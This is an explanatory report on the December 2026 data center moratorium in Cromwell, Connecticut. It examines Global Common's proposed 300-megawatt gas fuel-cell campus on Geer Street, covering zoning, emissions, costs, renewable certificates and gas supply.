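# The Data Center Moratorium in Cromwell, Connecticut

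## What happened in Cromwell, and who decides what is built there?

In December 2026 Cromwell, a town in central Connecticut, put a six-month moratorium on data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. A developer wanted to build the state's largest one there. Moritz reported in *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers* (2026), for the nonprofit news site CT Mirror, that hundreds of residents turned out to protest. The town's Planning and Zoning Commission, which writes the local land-use rules and decides on applications to build, held a public hearing on December 3, and the moratorium was reported the next day. *Cromwell passes data center moratorium* (Pennello, 2026) put the project at at least 60 times the size of the largest data center now operating in Connecticut. At least one speaker at the hearing supported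 the project.

Cromwell is a town of about 14,000 people on the west bank of the Connecticut River in Middlesex County, just north of the small city of Middletown and a short drive south of Hartford, the state capital. An elected town council governs it, and a town manager runs the departments. The project appears to be a 300-megawatt campus on 130 acres at 76 Geer Street, which a company named Global Common LLC was advertising by April 2026 on LoopNet, a property-listing site. The campus would make its own electricity from natural gas in fuel cells, which use a chemical reaction instead of burning the fuel. Global Common told prospective tenants and investors that it had already secured "strong municipal support" but did not name the supporters. Who they are matters because, in a Connecticut town, the officials who can welcome a project and the officials who can approve it often sit on different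 bodies.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center houses servers, storage devices and the network equipment that connects them. *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), a report for Connecticut's legislature, traces data centers back to the rooms that held early computers in the 1940s. As computers shrank, most companies kept their own machines on the premises, sometimes in a closet. In the 2000s and 2010s, cloud computing moved much of that hardware into separate buildings, where an outside company maintains it for many customers. Email, web searches and streaming video all run through data centers.

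Data centers vary so much in size that a neighbor who hears only that one is coming learns very little. Connecticut Public's *The demand for data centers is growing* (2026) describes a range from a few shelves in a university basement to a warehouse the size of nearly two hundred football fields.

Artificial intelligence has raised the upper end of that range. AI work runs largely on graphics processing units, chips that carry out many calculations at once, and Fitzpatrick notes that these use more energy than the central processing units in ordinary servers. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, so the building also needs more electricity for cooling. Besides AI, Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, cites cryptocurrency and cloud storage as causes of the boom.

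Companies have responded by building more "hyperscale" data centers. Fitzpatrick cites an industry definition of the term: at least 5,000 servers, at least 10,000 square feet and a power rating above 100 megawatts. A chain drugstore is about 10,000 square feet, so the power rating is what sets these centers apart. Other people use the word more loosely, for any very large data center built for one or a few of the big technology companies. The US Department of Energy estimated that data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's consumption, up from 60 terawatt-hours in 2016. It projected that their share would reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

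A megawatt is a rate of electricity use or production, equal to a million watts or a thousand kilowatts. Something that draws one megawatt for one hour has used one megawatt-hour. A household comparison makes the scale easier to picture:

- Take a home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month, a common round figure for a Connecticut electric bill.
- A month has about 730 hours, so the home draws 700 ÷ 730, or about 0.96 kilowatts, on average.
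- One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and 1,000 ÷ 0.96 comes to about 1,040 homes.

One megawatt powers about a thousand homes, so 300 megawatts would power about 300,000, and the town has 14,000 people. This comparison assumes the data center runs at its full rated power day and night. One with empty halls or idle machines would use less.

The power that reaches the computers, known as the IT load, is smaller than the power the whole site needs, because cooling and other equipment use the rest. Developers may quote either figure, and Global Common did not specify in its advertisement whether its 300 megawatts referred to the IT load or the whole site.

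### Zoning in a Connecticut town

Connecticut leaves most land-use decisions to its towns, which make them through zoning. A town divides its land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. The Geer Street site is in a district coded BP, and Global Common described the parcel as industrially zoned. The commission's power over a project depends on how its rules treat that use in the district where it is proposed.

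Some uses are allowed by right. The owner files a site plan, a detailed drawing of features such as buildings, driveways, parking and drainage, and the commission must approve it if it meets the written standards, even if neighbors object. Other uses need a special permit. The commission holds a public hearing and applies broader tests, such as the effect on traffic or the surrounding neighborhood, and it can attach conditions or refuse the permit. If the district's rules don't mention a use, an owner generally cannot build for that use unless the rules change.

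The commission can change the zoning regulations, and it has far more freedom when it does so than when it reviews a site plan. In Wallingford, a town southwest of Cromwell, for example, a developer called Charter Development Group asked the Planning and Zoning Commission to add data centers to the permitted uses in one district, an area of watershed land near Interstate 91. Property owners in the district objected, and the hearing stretched over three months. The commission was free to refuse the request, but it approved a modified version by four votes to one, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Wallingford OKs zoning change to allow data centers*.

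Whether a data center can be built can depend on how the zoning code defines it. Many codes are older than the current wave of data centers, so a very large building may fit a category that the drafters meant for something much smaller. Groton, on the Connecticut coast, classed data centers as telecommunications facilities until 2022, when its commission wrote a separate definition based on a group of networked servers in one place, according to The Day's *Groton approves one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*.

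A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of building, which gives a town time to rewrite its rules before it has to apply them. *Zoning Moratorium on Battery Energy Storage Systems and Data Centers* (Mullen, 2026), drafted for Morris, a small town in the northwest of the state, is typical. It is based on sections 8-2 and 8-7 of state law, the Connecticut General Statutes, and its first stated purpose is to allow time to study effects on land use, the environment, infrastructure and public safety. A moratorium doesn't determine whether a data center is a good idea or what the new rules will contain, and they could turn out stricter or more welcoming than the old ones.

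Different bodies adopt these moratoriums in different towns. In Morris and Groton, the zoning commission was responsible. In Trumbull, the Town Council approved a two-year moratorium in September 2026 (Larkin, 2026, *Trumbull Town Council Oks moratorium on new data centers*). New Haven's proposed moratorium would need a vote by the Board of Alders, the city's legislature, after a review by the City Plan Commission (Hartford Business Journal, *New Haven weighs 12-month moratorium on data center development*).

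A town council still has real influence over a data center when a separate commission controls zoning, but that influence is mostly financial. The council can negotiate a host municipality fee agreement, a contract under which a data center that is exempt from local property tax pays the town a set fee instead. It cannot grant zoning approval. In Groton, planning official Deborah Jones explained in CT Examiner's *Groton Approves One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2022) that the town's moratorium would not affect fee talks between the council and a developer, but would block any application to the commission. A developer could therefore have a signed agreement with the council and still have no permission to build.

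The Connecticut Siting Council, a state body, rather than the town, decides where power plants and certain other energy and telecommunications facilities may go. Earlier Cromwell cases on a state list include an application for a cell tower on Main Street and a compressor for the Algonquin gas pipeline, which was approved in 1981. A data center that generates its own electricity on the scale Global Common advertised would need the state's approval for the generating plant and the town's approval for the building.

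A project that pairs a data center with its own power source can stall on either part. NE Edge, a developer, planned about 1.5 million square feet of data center space beside the Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, to be powered by the plant. The project stalled in January 2024, when the Siting Council refused to change the boundary of the Millstone site. Hartford Business Journal (2026) reported that a plan in New Britain to pair a data center with a fuel cell had moved forward on the power side by February 2026, but nobody had started on the data center.

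### How few data centers Connecticut has

Nobody keeps an official count of data centers in Connecticut. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers through permits, utility filings and satellite images, knew of two in operation in the state on November 15, 2026, with none under construction and five planned. Baxtel's *Connecticut Data Center Market*, a commercial directory, lists 23 facilities. The counts differ mostly because they use different criteria. Cleanview's *Data centers in Connecticut* explains that some directories treat each operator's room inside a shared building as a facility and include many small sites, while Cleanview counts whole buildings and concentrates on large ones. Cleanview's narrower count is more useful for judging how unusual the Cromwell project is.

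Either way, the existing data centers are small. Baxtel lists 15 megawatts at a site in Trumbull, 10 across two CyrusOne sites, and 3 for Blue Hill Data Services. Those add up to 28 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Global Common advertised for Cromwell.

These numbers also allow a rough check on Pennello's "60 times". If that figure compares power, and if the Cromwell project is 300 megawatts, the largest data center now running in the state draws about 5. That would fit one of CyrusOne's two sites if they split their 10 megawatts evenly, and Cleanview ranks a CyrusOne campus first among those in operation. It does not fit Trumbull, because Cromwell would be only 20 times as large. But Trumbull is a doubtful comparison. The site was once the Nasdaq stock exchange's data center, and Larkin's September report included a photograph of demolition work on one of its three buildings. *Trumbull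 could become home to one of CT's first AI data centers* (Pennello, 2026) described a decades-old facility that might be converted for AI despite the town's moratorium. A factor of 20 is therefore probably the low end, and even that would make the Cromwell project far larger than any data center the state has now.

Experts who spoke to Hartford Business Journal attributed the scarcity mainly to a dense population and expensive power. Connecticut businesses pay about 21 to 23 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, against 13.19 cents nationally, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Grid Pressure* (2026). A one-megawatt load running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.9 million at 22 cents per kilowatt-hour and just under $1.2 million at the national average. For a 100-megawatt data center, the difference would be about $77 million a year, though a customer that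 large would probably negotiate its own price. The high price of power also helps explain why developers in Connecticut keep proposing to generate their own electricity.

Tax breaks have not done much to offset this. In 2021 the legislature created exemptions of 20 to 30 years for large data center investments, but by February 2026 only the insurer Cigna had applied, to upgrade its existing data center in Windsor. Fitzpatrick writes that New England had mostly stayed out of the boom when a committee of the six states examined it in 2024. Cleanview counts 5 campuses in Connecticut, 10 in Massachusetts and 255 in Virginia, including planned ones.

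Developers have proposed other big projects in the state, including the one at Millstone. Atlas Capital Group of New York also outlined a data center of about a million square feet in Bloomfield, just outside Hartford, but had not filed a formal application by February 2026. The plans that looked closer to construction were far smaller, such as a 4-megawatt facility in Bristol with fuel cells on site.

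*Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash* (Moritz and Lockhart, 2026) found in October that local bans and moratoriums had outpaced actual proposals. The coastal town of East Lyme had just banned data centers indefinitely, though no one had announced even a vague plan to build one there. In Cromwell, by contrast, residents were objecting to a particular project.

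## What did the developer plan to build?

Global Common planned a data center campus off Geer Street that would start at about 40 megawatts and could grow to 300 or more. Both figures cover only the IT equipment, so the whole site would need more power. They come from the company's web page *Connecticut Data Center Project*, last updated on September 29, 2026. The campus would run on its own fuel cells, and the company mentioned grid power only for offices and auxiliary equipment.

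This is very likely the project that residents protested, but the link is an inference. The company's page names Geer Street but not the town, while the LoopNet listing names both and describes the same three gas pipelines, owned by the energy company Enbridge. Pennello reported that the December 3 hearing concerned a proposed hyperscale data center in Cromwell that could become the state's largest. Global Common's project fits the town, size and timing, and a second proposal on that scale is very unlikely in a town of 14,000 people. An application naming the company would confirm the link, but Global Common had not filed one as of late September.

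### Two descriptions, six months apart

Global Common's plans changed between the listing, which was online by early April 2026, and the September page.

| | Listing, April 2026 | Company page, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 130 acres | 159 acres |
| Full size | 300 MW | "Up to 300+ MW" of IT load |
| Later expansion | More than 500 MW | Not mentioned |
| First phase | Not mentioned | About 40 MW of IT load |
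| Timing | In operation in the second quarter of 2028 | First phase 18–21 months after the equipment deposit; full size after 26–32 months, or in stages over several years |
| Town's position | "Strong municipal support already secured" | A letter from the town about the zoning |
| Partners sought | Tenants and equity partners | Land buyers, joint ventures or other partners |

The extra 29 acres probably belong to a second parcel. The April listing covered one lot, but in September Global Common described an option to buy two parcels and an "assemblage", a real-estate term for neighboring parcels joined into one site.

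The company gave no reason for dropping the 500-megawatt figure. It may have given up on the larger campus or just stopped advertising it. "Up to 300+" sets no firm limit, since the plus sign allows for more than 300.

By September, the opening date in the LoopNet listing had become hard to meet, based on the company's own figures. To have even the first phase running by the end of June 2028, Global Common would need to pay its equipment deposit by the end of December 2026, which was earlier than it planned to file a site plan. To have all 300 megawatts running by then, it would have needed to pay the deposits by the end of April 2026. The company did not list any deposit among the steps it had completed.

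The six-month moratorium pushes the dates back further, because it runs from early December 2026 to early June 2027 and the company had planned to file in early 2027. If the company paid its equipment deposits as soon as the moratorium ended, the first phase would open between December 2028 and March 2029, and the full campus between August 2029 and February 2030. Even those dates are optimistic, because few developers would commit to so much equipment before they had a permit.

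The company also became more specific about its support from the town. In September it cited a letter confirming that the zoning allows a data center by right. Such a letter does not mean that any official wants the project. It is unknown whether anyone in town government had offered more than this kind of confirmation in the spring.

### A project without a named operator

In September, Global Common held an exclusive option on the two parcels, which gave it the right, but not the obligation, to buy them on agreed terms within a set period. It had also drawn up a preliminary layout and begun to arrange a gas supply. One of its illustrations shows a fuel cell area in the northeastern corner. The company captioned its layout "site plan currently under review" without naming the reviewer. It had filed nothing for approval, so the review was presumably informal or done by its own advisers.

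The company was also looking for someone to share the project or take it over. In April, LoopNet's *Geer St Cromwell 130 Acres* listed the property as land for sale, while the description invited tenants and investors. By September, Global Common was open to "powered land sales". Powered land comes with an energy supply already arranged, and the buyer typically builds the data center, so Global Common's part in the project could end before construction began.

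The company marketed the campus to a wide range of customers. It emphasized that the site was midway between New York City and Boston on established fiber-optic routes, so data would travel only a short distance to customers in finance, biotechnology and AI. In April it also told prospective tenants that the cool Northeast climate would help keep operating costs below those in the southeastern United States. In neither description did the company name a tenant that had agreed to use the campus.

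This matters to neighbors because the operator makes many of the decisions that affect them. It chooses the computers, which largely determine the cooling system, including its water use and number of outdoor fans. The operator also decides how much backup equipment it needs and how fast to fill the halls. Global Common could promise limits on noise or water, but those limits would generally bind a later owner only if they were written into a permit or contract.

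Without an operator, it is also uncertain how much of the campus the company would build. A 300-megawatt data center costs billions of dollars, and lenders usually want a large customer to sign a lease before they finance one. The company might build only the 40-megawatt first phase, or it might fail to find a customer and build nothing.

A project of the same size in Vineland, New Jersey, was much further along when it came before local officials, and its developer could tell them who would use the building and what for. WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing* describes a 300-megawatt facility that DataOne is building for Nebius, an AI computing company, as part of a $17 billion deal with Microsoft. The first phase already had approval and was under construction when DataOne asked the city's planning board to let it power the site with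 fuel cells from Bloom Energy.

Starting without a customer is not unusual, though. Charter Development also had no specific tenant when it asked Wallingford to allow data centers in the town's watershed district, according to Hartford Business Journal. A developer in this position is trying to raise the value of a site by removing obstacles to building there, and zoning is one of the first. This makes the project harder for a town to judge, because much of the design is still undecided.

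Some of the missing detail may already exist in a "data room", a collection of project documents that Global Common offers to prospective partners who sign a nondisclosure agreement. The public descriptions are a short web page and a property advertisement, both written to attract business.

### What Global Common has built before

Global Common is an energy developer based in Garden City, on Long Island in New York. Marathon Capital (2021), a financial firm that advised the company on a joint venture, listed its projects at the time:

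- a 54-megawatt "peaking" plant, which runs only when demand for electricity is high
- two 12.5-megawatt plants that burn biomass, such as wood
- a plant that makes gas from organic waste and uses it for heat and power
- a factory able to make 150,000 tons of wood pellets a year
- several ethanol plants.

None of these is a data center, although the list was not exhaustive and the company now counts data centers among its lines of business. The three power plants with stated capacities total 79 megawatts. At full size, the Cromwell campus would need nearly four times that much power for its computers alone.

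The peaking plant is in Greenport, a village near the eastern end of Long Island. Global Common built it, according to The Suffolk Times' *Village approves peaking plant lease; power plant woes continue*. Haugland Group, which now owns the plant, says construction began in February 2003 and the plant entered service that July. That was fast, but the Long Island Power Authority had asked for the plant by summer and now buys its power under a long-term contract. Global Common had no comparable customer in Cromwell.

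Around 2015 the company tried to build a second peaking plant in Greenport. It first proposed a diesel plant, according to The Suffolk Times' *Village board considers new ‘peaking’ plant*. The plan had changed to natural gas by the time the village board unanimously approved lease terms. Global Common agreed to pay the village $10,000 a year per megawatt of capacity, but the parties would not sign until the project was further along. The plant probably never opened, since Marathon Capital listed only one peaking plant in 2021. As in Cromwell, the company had approached local officials while important parts of the project were undecided.

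The company did build its more recent projects in upstate New York, with a larger partner. In 2021 it formed a joint venture with UGI Energy Services, part of a large gas and electricity group, to turn dairy manure into pipeline gas. Marathon Capital had helped it find UGI. The venture opened its first plant at Spruce Haven Farm in September 2022, according to CNYBJ's *UGI Energy Services commissions new renewable natural-gas facility in Fleming*. UGI then announced a fourth project, at two more farms, due in the second half of 2024.

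These plants are tiny compared with the Cromwell proposal. The partners expected Spruce Haven to produce 50 million cubic feet of gas a year, with an energy content averaging about 1.7 megawatts. But the company prepared those projects and then brought in a bigger firm to complete them, which resembles what it was attempting on Geer Street.

Global Common has dealt with gas, permits and generating equipment for more than twenty years, which gives some reason for confidence in the power half of the plan. Its record gives much less reason for confidence in the data center, which would depend heavily on whoever joined or bought the project.

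### Would it be 60 times larger than any other in the state?

Pennello's description of the project as "at least 60 times bigger" than the largest data center operating in Connecticut makes most sense as a comparison of power. The existing data center is most likely a CyrusOne site of about 5 megawatts. Sixty times that is 300 megawatts, and "at least" would match the plus sign in Global Common's "300+".

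Floor area is a less likely measure, partly because Global Common did not publish a floor area. The Trumbull data center has 227,552 square feet, according to ENERGY STAR, the federal energy-efficiency program. Sixty times that would be about 13.7 million square feet, or 313 acres, nearly twice the area of the Geer Street site. However, the facility used in the comparison is unconfirmed, and floor area remains a possible measure if that facility was much smaller.

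The figure of 60 also applies only to the finished campus. The 40-megawatt first phase would be eight times the size of a 5-megawatt data center, but it would still exceed the 28 megawatts that Baxtel lists for Trumbull, CyrusOne and Blue Hill combined. So residents who objected to the project as the largest data center in the state would probably have been right about its size even if Global Common had never built a second phase.

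Expanding existing sites could narrow the gap. Owners can refit old data centers with the power and cooling that AI chips need, as Pennello described in *New England's old buildings and old data centers could be upgraded* (2026). Trumbull is one candidate, though it would have to grow twentyfold to match the full Cromwell campus.

### What the company promised for Geer Street

Global Common said the project would end a sand-and-gravel trucking operation that now uses a residential part of Geer Street, and would preserve open space along the road. The company also said the finished campus would occupy only about a third of the site, which would limit its effect on the view.

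The trucking claim is plausible, and the street might not be quiet even without a data center. How much residents would gain depends on how many trucks pass now and how long the gravel business would otherwise continue, and the company gave neither figure. It also didn't estimate construction traffic. Building the full campus could take more than two years, and longer still if the company built it in stages, and trucks would have to bring in concrete, steel, fuel cells and computers.

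A third of the 159 acres is 53, which would leave about 106 acres without data center buildings or equipment. Some of that land would probably stay open in any case, because the three pipelines cross the site and pipeline companies generally forbid building over their lines. The company did not mention a conservation easement for the rest, which is a legal agreement that would stop later owners from building there.

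That omission matters more because Global Common advertised 500 megawatts in April. A 500-megawatt campus would take up about 88 acres, more than half the site, if it used as much land per megawatt as the 300-megawatt version. The company could perhaps fit the extra capacity into less space with taller buildings or denser equipment. But without a binding limit, Global Common or a later buyer could also expand onto the open land.

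## How would the data center be powered, and what would that burn, emit and cost?

At full size, the Cromwell campus would use about a tenth as much electricity as all of Connecticut uses now, and would generate nearly all of that electricity on Geer Street from natural gas. Its fuel cells would release around a million tons of carbon dioxide a year but very little of the pollution that causes smog. Global Common estimated that the power could cost less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That estimate depends on income from renewable energy certificates, which Connecticut awards to fuel cells even when they run on natural gas.

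### How a fuel cell makes electricity from gas

A conventional gas plant uses the heat of a flame to turn a generator. A fuel cell needs neither the flame nor the generator. Global Common did not name a manufacturer or a type of cell. One likely candidate is the solid oxide fuel cell sold by Bloom Energy, the California company whose equipment DataOne chose for Vineland. ORNL's *Bloom Energy*, a catalog entry from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes blocks of 325 kilowatts that run at more than 800°C. They work like this:

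1. A filter removes sulfur from the gas, because sulfur damages the cell.
2. In the heat, methane (the main part of natural gas) reacts with steam and breaks up into hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
3. On the other side of a thin ceramic sheet, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes electrically charged.
4. The charged oxygen passes through the ceramic, which blocks loose electrons.
5. It combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to form water vapor and carbon dioxide, and gives up its extra electrons.
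6. The electrons travel back to the air side through an outside circuit, and that flow is the electric current.

A fuel cell turns each molecule of methane into one molecule of carbon dioxide and two of water, as burning does, so it emits as much carbon dioxide as a furnace using the same amount of gas. It can reduce emissions only by getting more electricity from that gas. Bloom Energy (2025) gives an efficiency of 65% to 53%, and the figure drops as the cells age.

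Much smog starts with nitrogen oxides, which form when the heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react. A fuel cell runs too cool to produce much of these gases. It still emits small amounts of carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (carbon-based vapors that also contribute to smog).

The computers alone would need about 920 of these blocks. In 2023 a developer called ReNew won state approval for a smaller project, with 18 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells beside a planned data center in Colchester, about 15 miles east of Cromwell. The Connecticut Siting Council's *Petition No. 1533A* (2023) describes a fenced compound of almost exactly one acre. At that density, 300 megawatts would cover about 17 acres, or roughly a third of the land that Global Common planned to build on.

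### Why developers make their own power

The main reason to use fuel cells is speed. A large new customer may wait years for a utility to build the lines and substations it needs, while fuel cells arrive in factory-made blocks. Jason Few, the chief executive of FuelCell Energy in Danbury, told a reporter for Hartford Business Journal's *All In* (2026) that data centers are challenged by how quickly they can get power as well as how much they need. Few sells fuel cells, but planned projects elsewhere support his point. American Electric Power, a large utility, plans a 702-megawatt Bloom fuel cell plant in Wyoming to supply Google (Williams, 2026, *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant*). SpaceX has applied for a permit for a data center in Texas with 4,300 megawatts of fuel cells (Kilgore, 2026, *SpaceX's Ambitious AI Data Center Project at Starbase*).

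At Connecticut's average business rate of about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant 300 megawatts would cost $578 million a year, compared with $263 million at 10 cents. Even if a large customer could negotiate a discount, a developer would have plenty of room to find power for less than the grid price.

Local manufacturers could supply only part of such a project in time. FuelCell Energy's factory in Torrington was making about 41 megawatts of equipment a year in March 2026 and had capacity for 100. Even at full capacity, it would need three years to make 300 megawatts, but Global Common said it could deliver the whole campus in 26 to 32 months.

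### What a year of operation would use and emit

The computers alone would use 2.63 million megawatt-hours a year if they drew 300 megawatts for all 8,760 hours. That is equal to nearly 10% of the roughly 27 million megawatt-hours that Connecticut's homes and businesses buy each year.

Cooling adds to the total and can take 20% to 30% of a data center's electricity, according to Hartford Business Journal. If cooling took 25% and the computers took the rest, the campus would need 400 megawatts. That is probably high for a new building. Bloom Energy (2025) sells fuel cells whose hot exhaust drives chillers, which would replace some of the electric cooling. Global Common did not say whether it planned to use the heat.

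The table gives both cases, using the emission rates that Bloom Energy (2026) publishes for its current model and the gas consumption from its 2025 data sheet. The worst-case figures in parentheses are upper limits from Bloom Energy's data sheet for an older model. Tons are US tons of 2,000 pounds, and a cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 British thermal units (Btu).

| | Rate per MWh | Computers only (300 MW) | With cooling (400 MW) |
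|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | | 2.63 million MWh | 3.50 million MWh |
| Natural gas | 5.8–7.1 million Btu | 14.7–18.1 billion cubic feet | 19.6–24.1 billion cubic feet |
| Carbon dioxide | 679–833 lb | 0.89–1.09 million tons | 1.19–1.46 million tons |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.003 lb (0.01) | 3.9 tons (13) | 5.3 tons (18) |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.013 lb (0.05) | 17 tons (66) | 23 tons (88) |
| Volatile organic compounds | 0.01 lb (0.02) | 13 tons (26) | 18 tons (35) |

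Actual totals would probably be lower, because no plant runs at full power all year. A fuel cell plant in Colchester produced 87.3% of its theoretical maximum in its most recent year, according to InfraSure's *Generate Colchester Fuel Cells, LLC*. At that rate, the campus would emit about an eighth less than the table shows.

The nitrogen oxide figures are very low for a plant of this size. In answers to the Siting Council, Bloom Energy (2017) cited a Connecticut standard of 0.15 pounds per megawatt-hour. A 300-megawatt generator that barely met that standard would emit about 197 tons a year, 50 times as much as the current Bloom model.

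The carbon dioxide is a much bigger concern. A typical American car emits about 4.6 metric tons a year, so powering the computers alone would emit as much as 176,000 to 216,000 cars. Bloom Energy's *How Bloom Reduces Emissions* compares the company's fuel cells with gas plants that emit an average of 970 pounds per megawatt-hour, which would mean the cells emit 14% to 30% less. But that average includes old plants. A modern plant that uses about 6,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour emits about 760 pounds, which is in the middle of the range for Bloom's cells.

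Bloom also argues that each unit of electricity from its cells replaces a dirtier unit from the grid. That is reasonable when a hospital or factory installs fuel cells to supply electricity it already uses, but a new data center would create the demand that its fuel cells serve. The campus would therefore reduce emissions only if the same computers would otherwise run somewhere with dirtier power.

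The Colchester design included equipment that could capture 95% of the carbon dioxide, and the Siting Council recommended using it at the owner's option. Global Common has not mentioned carbon capture for Cromwell. Connecticut has no pipeline or underground storage site for the captured gas, so a developer would need to find a buyer or ship it a long way.

### Would it avoid a federal air permit?

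Global Common said fuel cells would save time because their "negligible emissions" avoid the timelines of Title V of the federal Clean Air Act, which requires operating permits for major sources of pollution. The claim is probably right for the fuel cells, but it has weak points.

A plant normally counts as major if it could emit 100 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. In places with too much ozone, the main ingredient of smog, the threshold for nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds falls to 50 tons if the federal government classes the ozone problem as serious and 25 tons if it is severe. The Environmental Protection Agency moved the New York metropolitan ozone area, which includes Middlesex County, into the severe class in 2022 under its 2008 ozone standard, so 25 tons is the threshold to test against.

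At Bloom's current emission rates, the campus would stay below every limit, even at 400 megawatts. It would emit about 5 tons of nitrogen oxides, far below the limit, and 18 tons of volatile organic compounds, which is closer to the limit. At the older fuel cell model's upper emission rate, volatile organic compounds would reach 35 tons and require a permit. The 500-megawatt version that Global Common advertised in April would need about 667 megawatts with cooling and would emit 29 tons of these compounds even with the newer cells.

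Carbon dioxide does not count toward the threshold. According to the Siting Council's ruling, Connecticut dropped it from Title V in 2016, after the US Supreme Court decided *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. A plant could therefore emit a million tons of carbon dioxide a year without legally being a major source of air pollution.

Backup generators could emit more nitrogen oxides than the fuel cells. Global Common has not mentioned any generators, but data centers commonly keep diesel engines for emergencies. The federal limit for many large emergency engines is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. If nearly all of that were nitrogen oxides, engines producing 300 megawatts would emit 2.1 tons an hour. Two hours would exceed what the fuel cells emit in a year, and about ten hours would bring the site's total for the year to 25 tons. Owners often test each engine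 for half an hour a month, or six hours a year.

The law also applies to what a plant could emit, and regulators have traditionally assumed that an emergency engine runs 500 hours a year. At that rate, the site would emit more than 1,000 tons a year, which is not negligible. A developer can avoid this by accepting a binding limit on hours, buying engines with better exhaust controls, or installing spare fuel cells and batteries instead.

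Avoiding Title V might not save much time, because a new plant generally has 12 months after it starts operating to apply for that permit. The air permits that can delay construction come under a separate program, New Source Review, and Global Common did not say whether it expected to need a permit under that program.

### Why natural gas can earn renewable certificates

Connecticut requires companies that sell electricity to cover a share of their sales with renewable energy certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour. Most of that share must come from Class I, the state's top category. State law includes fuel cells in Class I alongside solar and wind power, whether or not their fuel is renewable. The Siting Council accordingly described the gas-fed cells in Colchester as a "low emission Class I renewable energy source."

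Counting fuel cells as renewable makes more sense as a policy on smog and local industry than on climate. Fuel cells reduce the pollution people breathe near power plants, and Connecticut is home to two leading manufacturers (Moritz, 2026, *CT makes fuel cells that power data centers. Here's what to know*). But the policy lets a supplier meet part of its renewable obligation with electricity that emits nearly as much carbon dioxide as electricity from a modern gas plant.

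Global Common cited bids of about $34 per megawatt-hour for 2028 certificates. At that price, the campus would earn about $89 million a year if it received a certificate for each of its 2.63 million megawatt-hours. The 40-megawatt first phase would earn about $12 million a year.

There are good reasons to expect less:

- The plant may not qualify in full. The technology belongs to Class I, but the state also has to accept the particular plant, and someone has to verify its output. It is unclear how the rules would treat a large plant whose electricity never reaches the public grid.
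- A 2028 price says little about this project. After the moratorium, even the first phase is unlikely to open before December 2028.
- The campus could push the price down. If suppliers had to cover 30% of Connecticut's 27 million megawatt-hours with Class I certificates, they would need about 8 million a year. One site would be offering a third of that, though suppliers elsewhere in New England might buy some.

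Ordinary customers pay for these certificates because suppliers include the cost in their prices. Spread across all the electricity sold in the state, $89 million comes to about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or $28 a year for a home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month. The campus would not add that amount to bills, since suppliers must buy a set share of certificates whether or not it is built, and more supply might make them cheaper. But payments that now support other Class I plants, including wind and solar farms, would go to a data center's gas-fed power supply instead. The campus would also contribute almost nothing to the cost of the certificates if it bought almost no electricity from the grid.

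The certificates also matter a lot to the developer's promise of power below 10 cents. The Colchester fuel cells had an estimated cost of $80 million for 18 megawatts, and American Electric Power's cost $4 billion for 702. Scaled to 300 megawatts, those projects suggest a price of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. A rough estimate of the cost per megawatt-hour, before any tax credits, looks like this:

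- Paying back the equipment over 20 years at 8% interest would cost $52 to $66.
- Gas at $5 per million Btu, delivered, would cost $29 to $36. Each extra dollar in the gas price adds $6 or $7.
- That makes $81 to $102 before maintenance, which is expensive for fuel cells. The Colchester plan involved replacing the working parts every five years.
- Selling certificates at $34 would bring the total down to between $47 and $68.

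Ten cents per kilowatt-hour is $100 per megawatt-hour, so the company's claim is plausible with the certificates. Without them, the cost would probably be near or above 10 cents. A change in state law or a fall in certificate prices would therefore be a serious risk for the campus's owner.

### Where the gas would come from

The three Enbridge pipelines are probably the main reason Global Common chose the site, but having a pipeline under the property does not give the company a right to the gas. A large user needs a supply contract for the gas and a transport contract for space in the pipe. With "firm" transport, the pipeline company guarantees that space every day, including the coldest days. Cheaper, interruptible service can stop when the line is full.

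By late September, Global Common had signed a gas supply agreement with Emera Energy, a gas and power trading company. It had requested, but not yet signed, a 20-year, fixed-price contract for firm transport from Ramapo, a hub in Rockland County, New York, to Cromwell. It was still arranging transport and supply farther upstream with other pipeline companies and with producers in the Marcellus shale, a gas field mainly under Pennsylvania and neighboring states.

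Global Common expected to sign the Enbridge contract in October 2026 but almost certainly did not. The company made its request in an Enbridge "open season", a period in which a pipeline company invites customers to commit to buying capacity. Its description fits Project Beacon, a proposed expansion of Enbridge's Algonquin pipeline east of Ramapo, although Global Common did not use that name. Beacon's binding open season ran from May 18 to July 1, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Enbridge* (2026). In early November, Enbridge said it expected to finalize customer contracts early in the new year, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Enbridge 3Q* (2026).

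The contract might also be for less than Global Common wants. Enbridge's chief executive, Greg Ebel, told analysts that demand had "significantly exceeded our initial expectations." Enbridge could respond by building a bigger expansion or by giving some applicants less than they requested. The computers alone would need 40 to 50 million cubic feet of gas a day, which is between 13% and 16% of the 300 million that Beacon would add, according to Ball (2026), in *Project Beacon Targets New England's Persistent Gas Flow Constraints*.

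Timing is a larger problem. Ball puts the new capacity at about November 2030. On Global Common's schedule, adjusted for the moratorium, the first phase could open almost two years earlier and the whole campus could be finished by February 2030. If the company is relying on Beacon, it would have several hundred megawatts of fuel cells without guaranteed gas delivery for most of a year.

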